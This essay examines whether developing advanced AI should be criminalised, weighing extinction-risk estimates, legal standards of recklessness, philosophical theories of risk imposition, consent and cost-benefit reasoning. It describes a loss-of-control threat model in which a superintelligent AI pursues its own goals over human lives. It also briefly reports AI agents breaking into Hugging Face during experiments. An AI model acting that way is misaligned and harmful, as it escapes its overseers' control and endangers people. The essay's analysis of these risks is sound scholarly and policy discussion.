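# Should creating advanced AI be a crime? Extinction risk, future generations and punishment

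## What is being claimed when AI development is called a crime?

Some critics now call it a crime to build advanced AI, meaning systems at least as capable as the best of today. A handful of companies do this work, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The heads of OpenAI and Meta have said that their companies are working on superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. People who run or work for several of these companies have said publicly that such a system might kill everyone. The main worry is loss of control. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that a machine far more capable than its makers will pursue goals they would endorse, and a machine with other goals might put those goals ahead of human lives. The companies continue partly because they expect great benefits and partly because they think somebody less careful would otherwise get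 there first.

Calling AI development a crime can mean four different things. The moral claim is that building advanced AI at the present level of extinction risk (the probability that an action or technology leads to the death of all humans) is wrong. The public-wrong claim adds that the wrong concerns the whole community, so the state may prosecute it. The legislative claim is that the law should make such work an offence from now on. The punishment claim is that people who have already done the work should be punished for it. Critics often treat the four as one, but an argument for one claim does not establish the next, and the people who make these arguments differ in how many of the claims they accept.

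### Who holds which claim

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) makes the moral claim that building ever more powerful systems without meaningful guarantees of safety is "morally impermissible". He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing the whole family in the car. No sane passenger would agree. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, faced a roughly similar choice over releasing GPT-5, except that nobody knew the probability, the possible benefit was far larger, eight billion people could die, and Altman had asked hardly any of them. Häggström thinks these differences give Altman an even stronger duty of restraint than the driver. He wants the companies to stop and calls for "fierce regulation" in the United States, with binding international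 agreements soon after, but he does not ask for trials or prison sentences.

An act can be gravely wrong without being a crime. Betraying a friend can be a grave wrong, but no decent state prosecutes it. Public and private wrongs differ in who has a complaint. A customer whose builder botches a kitchen can sue or let the matter drop, but the state can prosecute a burglar even when the homeowner would rather forget the break-in.

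*The Goal*, a page on the Extinction Bounties website, which proposes large fines for dangerous research, treats AI developers as criminals. It addresses readers who agree that risking humanity for a science project, "even slightly, should be considered a criminal act", and it compares the companies to the mafia and drug cartels. Another page, *Background Assumptions about Frontier AI Development*, gives the reason: anyone with a plan that would replace or jeopardise the human species must first convince far more than 99% of humankind. Few human projects could meet that standard, but it shows why the wrong would be public, since everyone bears the risk and therefore has standing to object. Häggström comes close to saying this when he calls it an injustice to proceed without democratic consent. Someone could still argue that AI work is wrong only in the way that a career in tobacco marketing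 might be, as a matter for the employee's conscience. That position is hard to maintain when the danger is to every living person, and the step from moral wrong to public wrong is probably the easiest of the three.

Moving from a public wrong to a new offence is harder to justify, because states have other ways to respond. They can license an activity, tax it, or make those who profit from it pay for the damage. Extinction Bounties itself presents its fines, which would be paid to whoever supplies the evidence, as a scheme that does not change the penal code.

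Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want courts to be able to impose prison sentences of up to 20 years for breaches of a ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI. Sanders's Senate office announced their bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Neither chamber's version had left committee when The Standard described them in *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, and Sanders plans to revive the bill in January, TechRadar reported in *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. The penalties would not apply to people who trained models before the rules existed, and a legislator can support the bill without thinking that those people should go to prison.

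In *Holly's basilisk*, Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, also considers punishment for past work. She writes that after a "warning shot", a disaster bad enough to turn the public against AI but small enough to survive, the people who built AI will stand trial and probably go to jail, whether or not a law forbade their work at the time. She presents this as a forecast, though she plainly welcomes it. The trial she imagines follows real deaths, so it would not be punishment for risk alone.

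Not everyone who makes these claims moves through them in order. Elmore argues for punishment without waiting for legislation, while Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, argues for legislation without any interest in retribution. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. He wants a worldwide ban backed by state force that people can predict and so avoid. He wants the law to prohibit Altman, like everyone else on Earth, from building superintelligence, and wants Altman to live otherwise without fear. Such a ban doesn't require blaming anyone. France forbids driving on the left without judging the British immoral for doing so at home, and a state could forbid superintelligence as too dangerous while believing that the people who want to build it are honest and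 well-meaning.

### What developers and experts say about the risk

All four claims depend on the factual premise that the work carries a real chance of killing everyone. The best-known evidence for it comes from the developers. In May 2023 Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement, quoted in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That year Altman said the bad case was "lights out for all of us", and Amodei put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. Critics have quoted his figure ever since, usually as his odds of extinction. But ControlAI's *Extinction from AI* quotes him as saying that something might go "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which could leave survivors.

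More recent statements focus more on the speed of AI development than on the odds. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, collects several from the winter of 2025–26. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, said he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could. Hassabis said he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too, and Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on a similar condition. On 12 September 2026 Amodei publicly called for a slower pace and Altman agreed, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Later that month, on the day Sanders unveiled his bill to ban superintelligence, technology executives were urging the United Nations to act (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

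In October, however, Musk wrote that the spread of superintelligence to the stars would be a fine success for a biological bootloader (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system). Інше ТВ's *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (2026) summarises a column in which Sanders took this to mean that humanity is only a stepping stone. Altman and Amodei have also written at length about the good that AI could do. Platformer finds their essays notable because both men had spent years warning about AI's power to destroy.

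Employees tend to be blunter. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before 2030. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In video interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk at 10% or more, a figure he finds absurdly high, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, put it at about half. Palisade found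 its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that members of safety teams are over-represented, so the series is poor evidence of what the average engineer thinks.

A broader sample comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016. Its latest survey, published in September 2026, was answered in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. Their mean estimate of the chance that AI leads to human extinction or to a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was about 18%. The median was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and a quarter of respondents put the chance at 25% or more.

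The survey question also covers futures in which people survive but are disempowered, so a median of 10% does not mean that the typical researcher sees a 10% chance of everybody dying. The low response rate is another weakness, and staff of the leading companies are probably under-represented because those companies publish less than they used to. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a separate survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

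None of these numbers is a measured frequency, like an insurer's count of crashes per million journeys, because there are no past cases of superintelligence to count. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, said in September that a 10% chance within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Bloomberg's best answer to whether AI will kill us all was "nobody knows", and its second best was "probably not, but the odds are worryingly high", according to Insider.gr's retelling of the article, *Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*. The estimates are good evidence of what informed people believe but weak evidence of the true probability, so they do not show that the risk is large or that it is small.

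Many people think the extinction risk from advanced AI is negligible, and for them the moral claim fails. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* treats the runaway machine as a science-fiction trope, but grants that advanced AI needs a regulatory framework. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* rejects the scenario in its title. Axios's *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* notes that others regard talk of doom as another way to hype the product. The Cato Institute (2026) objects instead that a pause would sacrifice medical breakthroughs and better harvests, which could be a reason not to pause even if the risk were more than negligible.

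People who don't believe AI will cause extinction can still hold its developers at fault. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale but Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, thinks that OpenAI's experiments of summer 2026, in which its AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face, were "reckless". Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence* goes further. It doubts that AI will kill everyone, but imagines a neighbour, an amateur chemist, who says that his next experiment may cure cancer or may level the apartment block. It argues that one should call the police even if one suspects he is talking nonsense, because if he believes what he says, he should not be doing the experiment. This argument bases fault on what the chemist thinks he is doing rather than on the size of the danger, a distinction that criminal law also draws.

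### Conduct, state of mind and danger

Most crimes require both conduct and mens rea, a particular state of mind. Wishing a neighbour dead is not a crime, and an accident that no amount of care could have prevented usually isn't one either. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law that the American Law Institute completed in 1962, sets out four states of mind: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence.

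A man who throws a brick because he wants to smash a window acts with intention. If he throws it at a cat sitting behind the glass, he may not want the window to break, but he acts with knowledge because he is practically certain that it will. If he is on a roof tossing bricks into a skip beside the window, he may see that a throw could go wide and carry on because he doesn't want to climb down. He is then reckless, because he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. If it never occurs to him that there is a window, though anyone taking ordinary care would have looked, he is negligent.

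AI developers are usually accused of recklessness, which means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Each part of that definition can be disputed. Public warnings by Altman and Amodei are evidence that they were conscious of a risk. Whether the risk is substantial depends on estimates that nobody can check, and whether it is unjustifiable depends on what the benefits are worth. A developer who sincerely believes the danger isn't real is at worst negligent, even if he is wrong, so he is harder to convict of recklessness than one who openly acknowledges the risk.

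Many familiar crimes require harm, as manslaughter requires a death, but an endangerment offence requires only that someone create a danger. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still committed one. Only an endangerment offence would be useful for extinction, because no one would be left to prosecute a crime that required everybody's death. The philosopher Catriona McKinnon has proposed an offence of this kind called postericide, which is intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about near human extinction.

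Criminal liability also differs from civil liability. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, must generally prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and may punish. In a civil case, the injured party sues, usually for money, and usually needs to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. Civil claims mostly have to wait until damage has occurred, which would be too late in the case of human extinction. Noema's essay therefore argues that developers should be liable for generating risks too large to insure, and that courts could impose this liability when a system causes a smaller, related harm.

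Liability bills also use the vocabulary of mens rea. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February, would shield a developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report from liability for critical harms, unless it caused them "intentionally or recklessly". Under such a rule, victims of an AI disaster could have to prove recklessness just to get compensation.

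## Is it wrong to put people at risk if no harm follows?

Suppose a man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at his sleeping flatmate's head and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and she doesn't wake. He never does it again, and she lives to ninety without finding out. Almost everyone thinks he did her a grave wrong, yet it is hard to say what she lost, since she was neither injured nor frightened.

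Philosophers call a risk pure if it never turns into harm and the person exposed to it never learns of it. The extinction risk from advanced AI is close to a pure risk so far. Superintelligence has not killed anyone, and although some people worry about extinction, many of the eight billion who would die have probably never given it much thought. If pure risks wrong no one, then AI developers wrong hardly anyone by risking extinction unless it happens.

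### Is being at risk a harm?

One answer is that losing her safety was itself a harm to the sleeper. The legal theorist Claire Finkelstein defends this view. She holds that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, so whoever imposes one damages that interest and lowers the victim's welfare. She means objective risk, which depends on the gun, not on anyone's beliefs, and she adds that people would generally prefer not to run it. Many liberals think that the state may forbid only what harms others. If risk is a harm, lawmakers who accept that principle can forbid roulette without changing it.

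Stephen Perry, another legal theorist, replies that the risk leaves the sleeper no worse off. To find out whether something harmed her, we compare her life with the life she would have had without it, and here the two are the same. She would have preferred her flatmate to stay out of her room, but that preference seems to depend on her preference not to die. A father who wants his train to run on time so that he can see his daughter's school play gains nothing from a punctual train if the school has cancelled the play. Similarly, someone who wants to avoid the risk of being shot only because she doesn't want to be shot loses nothing if the gun doesn't fire.

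Treating risk as a harm also gives odd results when harms are added up. Suppose a prankster gives Ann a 50% chance of an electric shock and Bob a 25% chance of the same shock, and both get it. If the risk were a harm on top of the shock, Ann would have been harmed more than Bob, though both felt exactly the same thing. Finkelstein answers that the shock absorbs the harm of the risk. That corrects the total, but it means the risk adds to the harm only for people who escape the shock.

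Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, asks Finkelstein when the harm is supposed to happen. He imagines a lottery machine with twenty balls, wired to a gun that points at a man on a park bench and fires if number 13 comes out. There is no risk before anyone switches the machine on, and none after a ball comes out, because by then the gun has either fired or not. The risk exists only while the balls are tumbling, and the tumbling does nothing to the man. A guardian of his interests who could foresee that number 13 would stay in the machine would pay nothing to stop it. Rowe concludes that imposing a risk can be wrong even though the risk is not a harm, but he thinks it is less wrong for that reason.

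In another of Rowe's cases, the attacker loads a blank by mistake. She believes the man she aims at has a one-in-six chance of dying, and she wrongs him even though that risk isn't real. AI developers may be in her position without knowing it, because it may turn out that their systems could never have killed us.

Häggström recalls that before the first nuclear test in July 1945, three physicists studied whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They found this very unlikely, but ended their report by admitting that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and that further work was highly desirable. The test went ahead. Häggström finds a very similar caveat in the report OpenAI published when it released GPT-4 in 2023.

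We now know that the bomb set off in 1945 could not have ignited the atmosphere. The people in charge did not know this, and whether they acted wrongly depends on what they had reason to believe then. Likewise, if someone proved in 2040 that AI had been harmless all along, the proof would not by itself clear a developer who had estimated the risk at 10% and carried on. Whether such luck should affect punishment is a separate question.

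### Do people have a right not to be put at risk?

John Oberdiek, a philosopher of law, argues that putting people at risk can wrong them by limiting their freedom. He compares imposing a risk to laying a trap on a path. Even if nobody steps in it, walkers can no longer use the path safely, and people need a decent range of safe options to lead lives of their own choosing. A review in Jotwell (2013), an online journal that discusses recent legal scholarship, objects that this talk of limiting options is metaphorical.

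Another contribution to Jotwell compares two threats to a man in a chair. The first is a gun that will kill him only if he sits still, which takes away one option. The second is a contraption that will kill him if he moves, which takes away every option except sitting still. By Oberdiek's reasoning the contraption is much more serious, but a man who intends to stay in his chair would surely choose it over the gun.

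It is also unclear which option the flatmate took from the sleeper, who wasn't choosing anything at the time. Doing the same to a baby would be just as wrong, even though babies don't plan their lives. Oberdiek's account works better for AI. People can't avoid extinction the way walkers can go round a trap, and the risk makes any plan that needs the next twenty years, such as raising a child or paying off a mortgage, less safe. Narrowed options may be part of what makes the risk objectionable, but they can't be all of it, because babies are exposed to the risk too.

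A simpler explanation is that the flatmate gambled with a life that belonged to her. On this view, she has a right not to have others risk her life, and he violated it whether or not the gun went off.

Nearly everything people do puts somebody at risk. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), asked how low the probability of violating someone's rights must be before imposing that risk no longer violates their rights. Judith Jarvis Thomson, in "Imposing Risks" (1986), discussed the tiny risk of death that people impose on their neighbours when they light a gas stove. If the neighbours have a right against every such risk, nobody may light a stove without their consent, or drive anywhere without the consent of every pedestrian on the way. This is the problem of paralysis, which Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines as a practical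 challenge to anyone who believes in such a right.

An obvious repair is to limit the right to risks above a certain size, but Nozick doubted that anyone could find a principled place for the line, since stealing a penny violates a right just as stealing a car does. A threshold is also easy to get round. A factory that exposes ten neighbours to a one-in-a-hundred risk of death could build a taller chimney and expose ten thousand people to a risk of one in a hundred thousand. The expected number of deaths would still be 0.1, but if the threshold lay between the two risks, the factory would no longer violate anyone's rights.

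The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson accepts a right not to be put at risk, but he thinks it can be overridden if the risk is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving can pass this test, because drivers endanger one another and even people who never drive depend on ambulances and delivery vans. A vaccine programme passes if the children who run the risk of side effects also get the protection. It would fail if a state tried its vaccines on orphans for everyone else's benefit, and playing Russian roulette on a sleeping person fails completely.

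An AI release is harder to judge. The benefits might reach everybody, and the next section considers how large they would have to be. But the exchange is unequal, because a few companies impose the risk and hardly anyone else could impose a comparable one on them. Developers can reply that they would die along with the rest of us. That is some evidence that they are sincere, but it gives the rest of us nothing in exchange, just as a taxi passenger gains nothing from a reckless driver being in the same car.

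Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, don't need to posit a right against risk. In the simplest version of their view, a risky act is wrong if some alternative has a better expected outcome. We calculate an expected outcome by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding the products. The flatmate acted wrongly because he took a one-in-six chance of causing a death for a moment's excitement. Careful driving and good vaccines pass this test, so the view avoids paralysis. Whether creating advanced AI is wrong then depends on how large the risk and the benefits are.

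But adding up benefits and risks can justify too much. Suppose the flatmate streams his game online and each viewer gets a little pleasure from it. With enough viewers, their total pleasure would outweigh a one-in-six chance of death, so by this reasoning he would have done the right thing. Most people would say that the size of his audience doesn't affect whether he acted wrongly.

### What could each person reasonably reject?

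Contractualists avoid that result by refusing to add up small gains to different people. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's well-known version, an act is wrong if someone affected could reasonably reject the principles that would allow it, and this depends on the strongest complaint that any single person has. So no number of cured headaches can justify leaving one person to die. Contractualists can also condemn the flatmate, however many people are watching, because the sleeper's complaint is much stronger than any one viewer's complaint about being bored.

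Contractualists can judge a risky act ex ante, by each person's prospects before anyone acts, or ex post, by the complaint of whoever ends up harmed. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) presents this choice as a dilemma. Counting ex post complaints makes most public policy hard to justify, but if contractualists consider only expected outcomes, it is unclear how their advice differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

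Driving illustrates the first half of the dilemma. A national road network is certain to kill somebody, and that person's complaint about losing her life outweighs any one motorist's complaint about a slower journey, so an ex post contractualist seems obliged to close the roads. Ex ante, a pedestrian has little to complain about, because her risk is small and the roads bring her ambulances and groceries and let her travel.

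The best-known defence of the ex ante approach is Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015). Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) describes Frick's main example before arguing against his conclusion. In Frick's example, a virus will kill a million children unless they get one of three vaccines. The first saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about a thousand will die, and nobody can tell which. The third also leaves a thousand children to die, but doctors know who they are, because the vaccine doesn't work on their genotype.

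A contractualist who judges ex post picks the first vaccine, because death grounds a stronger complaint than a paralysed leg. Frick prefers the second to the first and the first to the third. He asks what we would choose if we cared about only one child. Suppose full health is worth 10, life with one paralysed leg 8 and death 0. The first vaccine gives the child 8 for certain and the second gives 9.99 on average, so anyone who loved the child would choose the second. All million children are in the same position, so the doctors can afterwards tell every family, including the families of the dead, that they did what was best for that child on the information they had. They could not say this to the families of the thousand children whose deaths under the third vaccine were known in advance.

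Rüger finds this argument seductive but thinks it also supports conclusions we should reject. In his example, a villain has put twenty-six hostages into glass boxes. He will either shoot at the one box made of ordinary glass and kill the person inside, or shoot at the other twenty-five, whose heavy glass will deflect the bullets but leave the hostages with permanent disfigurements that lower their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists save Zeta. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected well-being is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so Frick would have to let someone die to spare twenty-five people a fairly minor injury. Rüger can't see why hiding the hostages' identities should make any difference, and he thinks contractualists have reintroduced aggregation.

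An AI release resembles the second vaccine in that nobody can identify in advance a group of people who will lose by it. But the children would all have died without a vaccine, whereas most people alive today can expect to live for decades without superintelligence. A healthy twenty-year-old has a strong complaint against a 10% chance of death, even when we judge it ex ante, and she would need to gain a great deal for the gamble to be worthwhile.

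The ex ante method can give a startling answer when some people would gain more than others from a release. Suppose a release would expose everyone to a one-in-ten chance of death, do nothing for the healthy, and give a woman with a fatal illness a one-in-five chance of a cure and a normal lifespan. She will die without the release but has an 18% chance of living with it. Each healthy person loses a 10% chance of living, so hers is the strongest individual claim. Unless a complaint about being killed counts for more than a complaint about not being saved, the method favors the release, however many billions of people it endangers.

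Frick considers a smaller version of this problem. He would spend money on rescuing one trapped miner, Jones, even if the same money could cut the risk of a fatal accident for a hundred other miners from 3% to 1% and so save two lives on average. But he concedes that if the number of expected deaths is large enough, we should leave Jones and make the mine safer, and that contractualists must then also appeal to a separate concern for the total loss of life. With eight billion people at risk, the case for protecting them would rest almost entirely on that separate concern.

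Suikkanen proposes a hybrid view, which compares people's objections by both the harms that occur and the risks people have to live under. On a view like that, developers could be answerable to us now for the risk, even if the catastrophe never comes.

### One risk that everyone shares

If a company exposes each of a million people to an independent one-in-a-million risk of death, as with a drug's rare side effects, one person will die on average. There is a 37% chance that nobody dies, a 37% chance that exactly one person does, and an 18% chance that two do. The chance of ten or more deaths is about one in nine million.

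Now suppose the risks are linked, so that either all million people die or none do. Each person still faces a risk of one in a million, and the expected number of deaths is still one. But in 999,999 cases out of a million nobody dies, and in the remaining case everyone does.

Extinction risk is of the second kind, and the two kinds are hard to tell apart using the theories above. Ex ante contractualists look at each person's prospects, which are identical in both cases. Consequentialists who count expected deaths get one in each case. Ex post contractualists do worst if they weight the strongest complaint by the probability that somebody will have it. With independent risks, there is a 63% chance that at least one person dies and so has the gravest possible complaint. With the shared risk, the chance is one in a million, so the complaint against the company that might kill everybody at once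 appears over 600,000 times weaker. Francis (2024) argues in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* that we should sometimes prevent a small risk of serious harm to a large number of people, contrary to the most popular versions of the ex ante and ex post views.

Someone could argue that the shared risk is the fairer of the two. When a thousand children die so that the rest can keep the use of both legs, some people lose everything while others benefit. A risk that either spares everyone or kills everyone doesn't sacrifice some people for others, and the people who imposed it would be among the dead if it killed everyone.

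That argument has some force when the group is small, but much less when the group is all of humanity. If a drug starts killing patients, doctors notice and a regulator can withdraw it. Road deaths lead to better brakes and lower speed limits. Human extinction would leave no one to learn from it, and many years without one are weak evidence of safety when AI systems keep getting more powerful.

No one could pay compensation after an extinction. Nozick considered letting people take risks if they compensate anyone they hurt, and *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* notes that compensation is often part of the case for allowing risky practices. It also argues that ex ante contractualists can't explain why victims should get compensation.

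The losses would also differ in kind. A town that loses one resident still has its schools, its language and people to bury the dead. Extinction's effect on future generations is a separate question, but even if we count only people alive today, a million deaths at once seem to destroy more than a million deaths spread among people who survive.

### Could everyone agree to it?

All of this would matter less if people had agreed to the risk. In Häggström's taxi case, the driver wants to jump an opening drawbridge, but he asks his passengers first. They know the odds and what they stand to gain, and he will wait if they refuse. If they agreed, he would still be a fool, but he would not have gambled with their lives without their knowledge, as the sleeper's flatmate did.

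It is much easier to get consent from three people in a taxi than from eight billion people. Häggström discusses a problem Hansson raised with borrowing the idea of informed consent from medicine. A patient can refuse an operation. If everyone affected by a large project had the same power, a single refusal would stop it, and few railways or power stations would get built. If they don't have that power, Hansson thinks it inappropriate to talk about informed consent, because individuals cannot opt out. Häggström concludes that the medical idea doesn't suit engineering on this scale well. The closest parallel he finds in the literature is geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate, which nobody can opt out of either.

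Häggström asks for democratic consent instead. This would require elections centred on AI risk and voters who understood the subject. He wants voters to decide on more than extinction risk, because he expects AI to disrupt the labour market and much of the rest of society even if nobody dies.

A majority vote is a weaker justification for imposing a risk than consent. If three of the sleeper's four flatmates voted for roulette, the game would be no more acceptable. We let majorities decide about motorways and nuclear power partly because the losers can campaign, win the next election and close the power station, but no later vote could reverse an extinction.

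It is also unclear who should vote. The leading companies are mostly American, but Americans make up only about 4% of the people these companies put at risk, and they can't consent on behalf of everyone else. No worldwide electorate exists. The nearest substitute would be a treaty that many legislatures had debated and approved, which would still leave out children and everyone who lives under a dictatorship. Even so, a treaty would be the best procedure available, and its defects don't excuse a company that has tried no procedure at all.

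Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* quotes a 2016 interview in which Sam Altman said that OpenAI was planning a way for much of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board. He explained that in other people's place, he would wonder why OpenAI's founders got to decide what happened to him. OpenAI did not carry out the plan. The article lists the members of its present board, most of whom are current or former executives, and says that AI companies have never asked the public whether it wants their systems.

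In 2023 OpenAI paid for experiments in public deliberation about how its models should behave, and Anthropic had about a thousand Americans help draft rules for one of its models. But both companies took it for granted that they would go on building AI, so neither exercise amounted to asking for consent to the risk.

Truthdig confidently claims that the public would vote to shut down AI development entirely, but the poll figures it gives don't show that. In a 2026 Pew study, half of American adults said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and only 10% said it made them more excited than concerned. A person can dislike chatbots and still want AI to look for a cancer drug. Häggström cites more relevant polls as evidence that a silent majority, at least in the West, favors slowing the race to superintelligence.

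Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has hardly accepted a chance of extinction, though a company might take it as a kind of approval that millions of people use AI products every day. People who never use these products face the same risk. The companies have a better argument, which is that elected governments have heard company leaders' warnings since 2023 and still let the companies work. This is a kind of permission, but it falls well short of what Häggström asks for, and in 2025 he saw neither the elections nor the informed voters that his standard would require.

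## What chance of killing everyone could the benefits of AI justify?

When a company risks other people's lives, how badly it acts depends partly on how likely they are to die and on what they stand to gain. The simplest calculation counts only people now alive. Häggström multiplies eight billion people by a one-in-a-million chance of extinction and gets 8,000 expected deaths, "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". A 1% chance gives 80 million expected deaths, and a 10% chance gives 800 million.

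Häggström is cautious about this sum because it multiplies a very small probability by a very large loss. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that even a slim chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God, and philosophers have distrusted arguments of this kind ever since. Crossing a street carries some minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe, just as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war, but nobody should stay indoors for that reason. Häggström would not be concerned if GPT-5 had a 10<sup>-30</sup> chance of ending civilisation. Decision theorists still disagree about when such multiplication stops making sense. So he gives the 8,000 deaths very serious weight, but he does not conclude from them alone that the gamble is forbidden, or say how large a benefit would justify it.

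This worry matters little if the risk is anywhere near what many developers say it is. A one-in-ten chance is not tiny, and people insure their houses against much smaller risks. Häggström puts the current risk "well into the realm of double-digit percentages". At that level, the argument doesn't depend on an exotic theory of small probabilities or on counting the possible people of the far future.

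### The Faust parameter

In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that we could all learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own might be as high as 2%. At the time, he was spending a year at OpenAI working on safety.

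Aaronson's reason was curiosity. He thought a language model clever enough to be terrifying would also be clever enough to prove theorems that we can't, and perhaps to explain what came before the Big Bang or why there is anything at all. He also recalled that the campaigners who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s were sure they were saving the world, but in his view they pushed it towards fossil fuels and a climate catastrophe. Häggström reports a different reason for accepting the 2%, which is that AI might save us from the many other things that threaten to wipe us out. Aaronson does hope for something like that, but he didn't give it as his reason for accepting the 2%.

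Some readers took the figure for an estimate of the actual danger. Aaronson corrected them a few weeks later in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* but, when asked for an estimate, gave almost the same number. He put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at around 2%, and the chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity at about the same or higher. He therefore favoured going ahead with extreme caution. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, he adds that he can imagine a story in which the next model saves the world as easily as one in which it kills his children.

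A 2 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths, about twice the death toll of the Second World War. The 2 per cent figure also applied to a very large benefit. Someone who would accept that risk to get the answer to every great question need not accept it for a slightly better chatbot.

Häggström's main objection is that risks accumulate. If Sam Altman may take a 2% risk with GPT-5, he may presumably take it again with GPT-6 and GPT-7, and Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek may take it with their own models. If each release carries an independent 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving ten releases is 0.98^10, or about 82%. The chance first drops below half at the 35th release, when it is 49%. To keep the total risk of 35 releases down to 2%, each would have to carry a risk of about one in 1,700.

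But the releases may not be independent. Perhaps there is a 2% chance that present training methods produce machines that kill everyone, and a 98% chance that they never do. In that case the first release would carry the whole 2% risk, and the next 34 would add none. Real releases probably fall between these two cases. Surviving GPT-5 is some evidence that GPT-6 will be safe, but each new model can do things the last one couldn't, and surviving a model too weak to kill everyone is little evidence that a stronger one would be safe. Either way, a limit on each release doesn't limit the total risk, so a sensible Faust parameter would have to cover the whole programme and all the companies in it.

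### Igniting the atmosphere

Manhattan Project physicists faced a similar question when they checked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The bomb would heat the surrounding air enough that nitrogen nuclei might fuse. Fusion releases energy, which would heat the neighbouring air, and the reaction could spread around the planet if each heated region gained more energy than it lost.

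Emil Konopinski and two colleagues compared the energy that nitrogen reactions would release with the energy that would be lost. Hot electrons give off radiation, which carries energy away because air is transparent to it. The physicists did not know from experiment how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so they deliberately assumed far more reactions than they expected. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin shrank at extreme temperatures, but only bombs much larger than those under consideration could produce them, and at that scale another effect would remove still more energy.

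The physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. They left open a "distant" possibility that the air could burn in some less simple way, and they warned that even a fire that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere worldwide. Häggström treats their closing request for further work as a warning that the project ignored, but nobody could have read that request before the test. Although the physicists had looked into the question earlier, the report he cites is dated 1946.

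Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, supposedly would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had exceeded about three in a million. The novelist Pearl Buck reported this in 1959, after interviewing him. With the population of 1945, a chance of three in a million means roughly 7,000 expected deaths, close to the figure that troubles Häggström.

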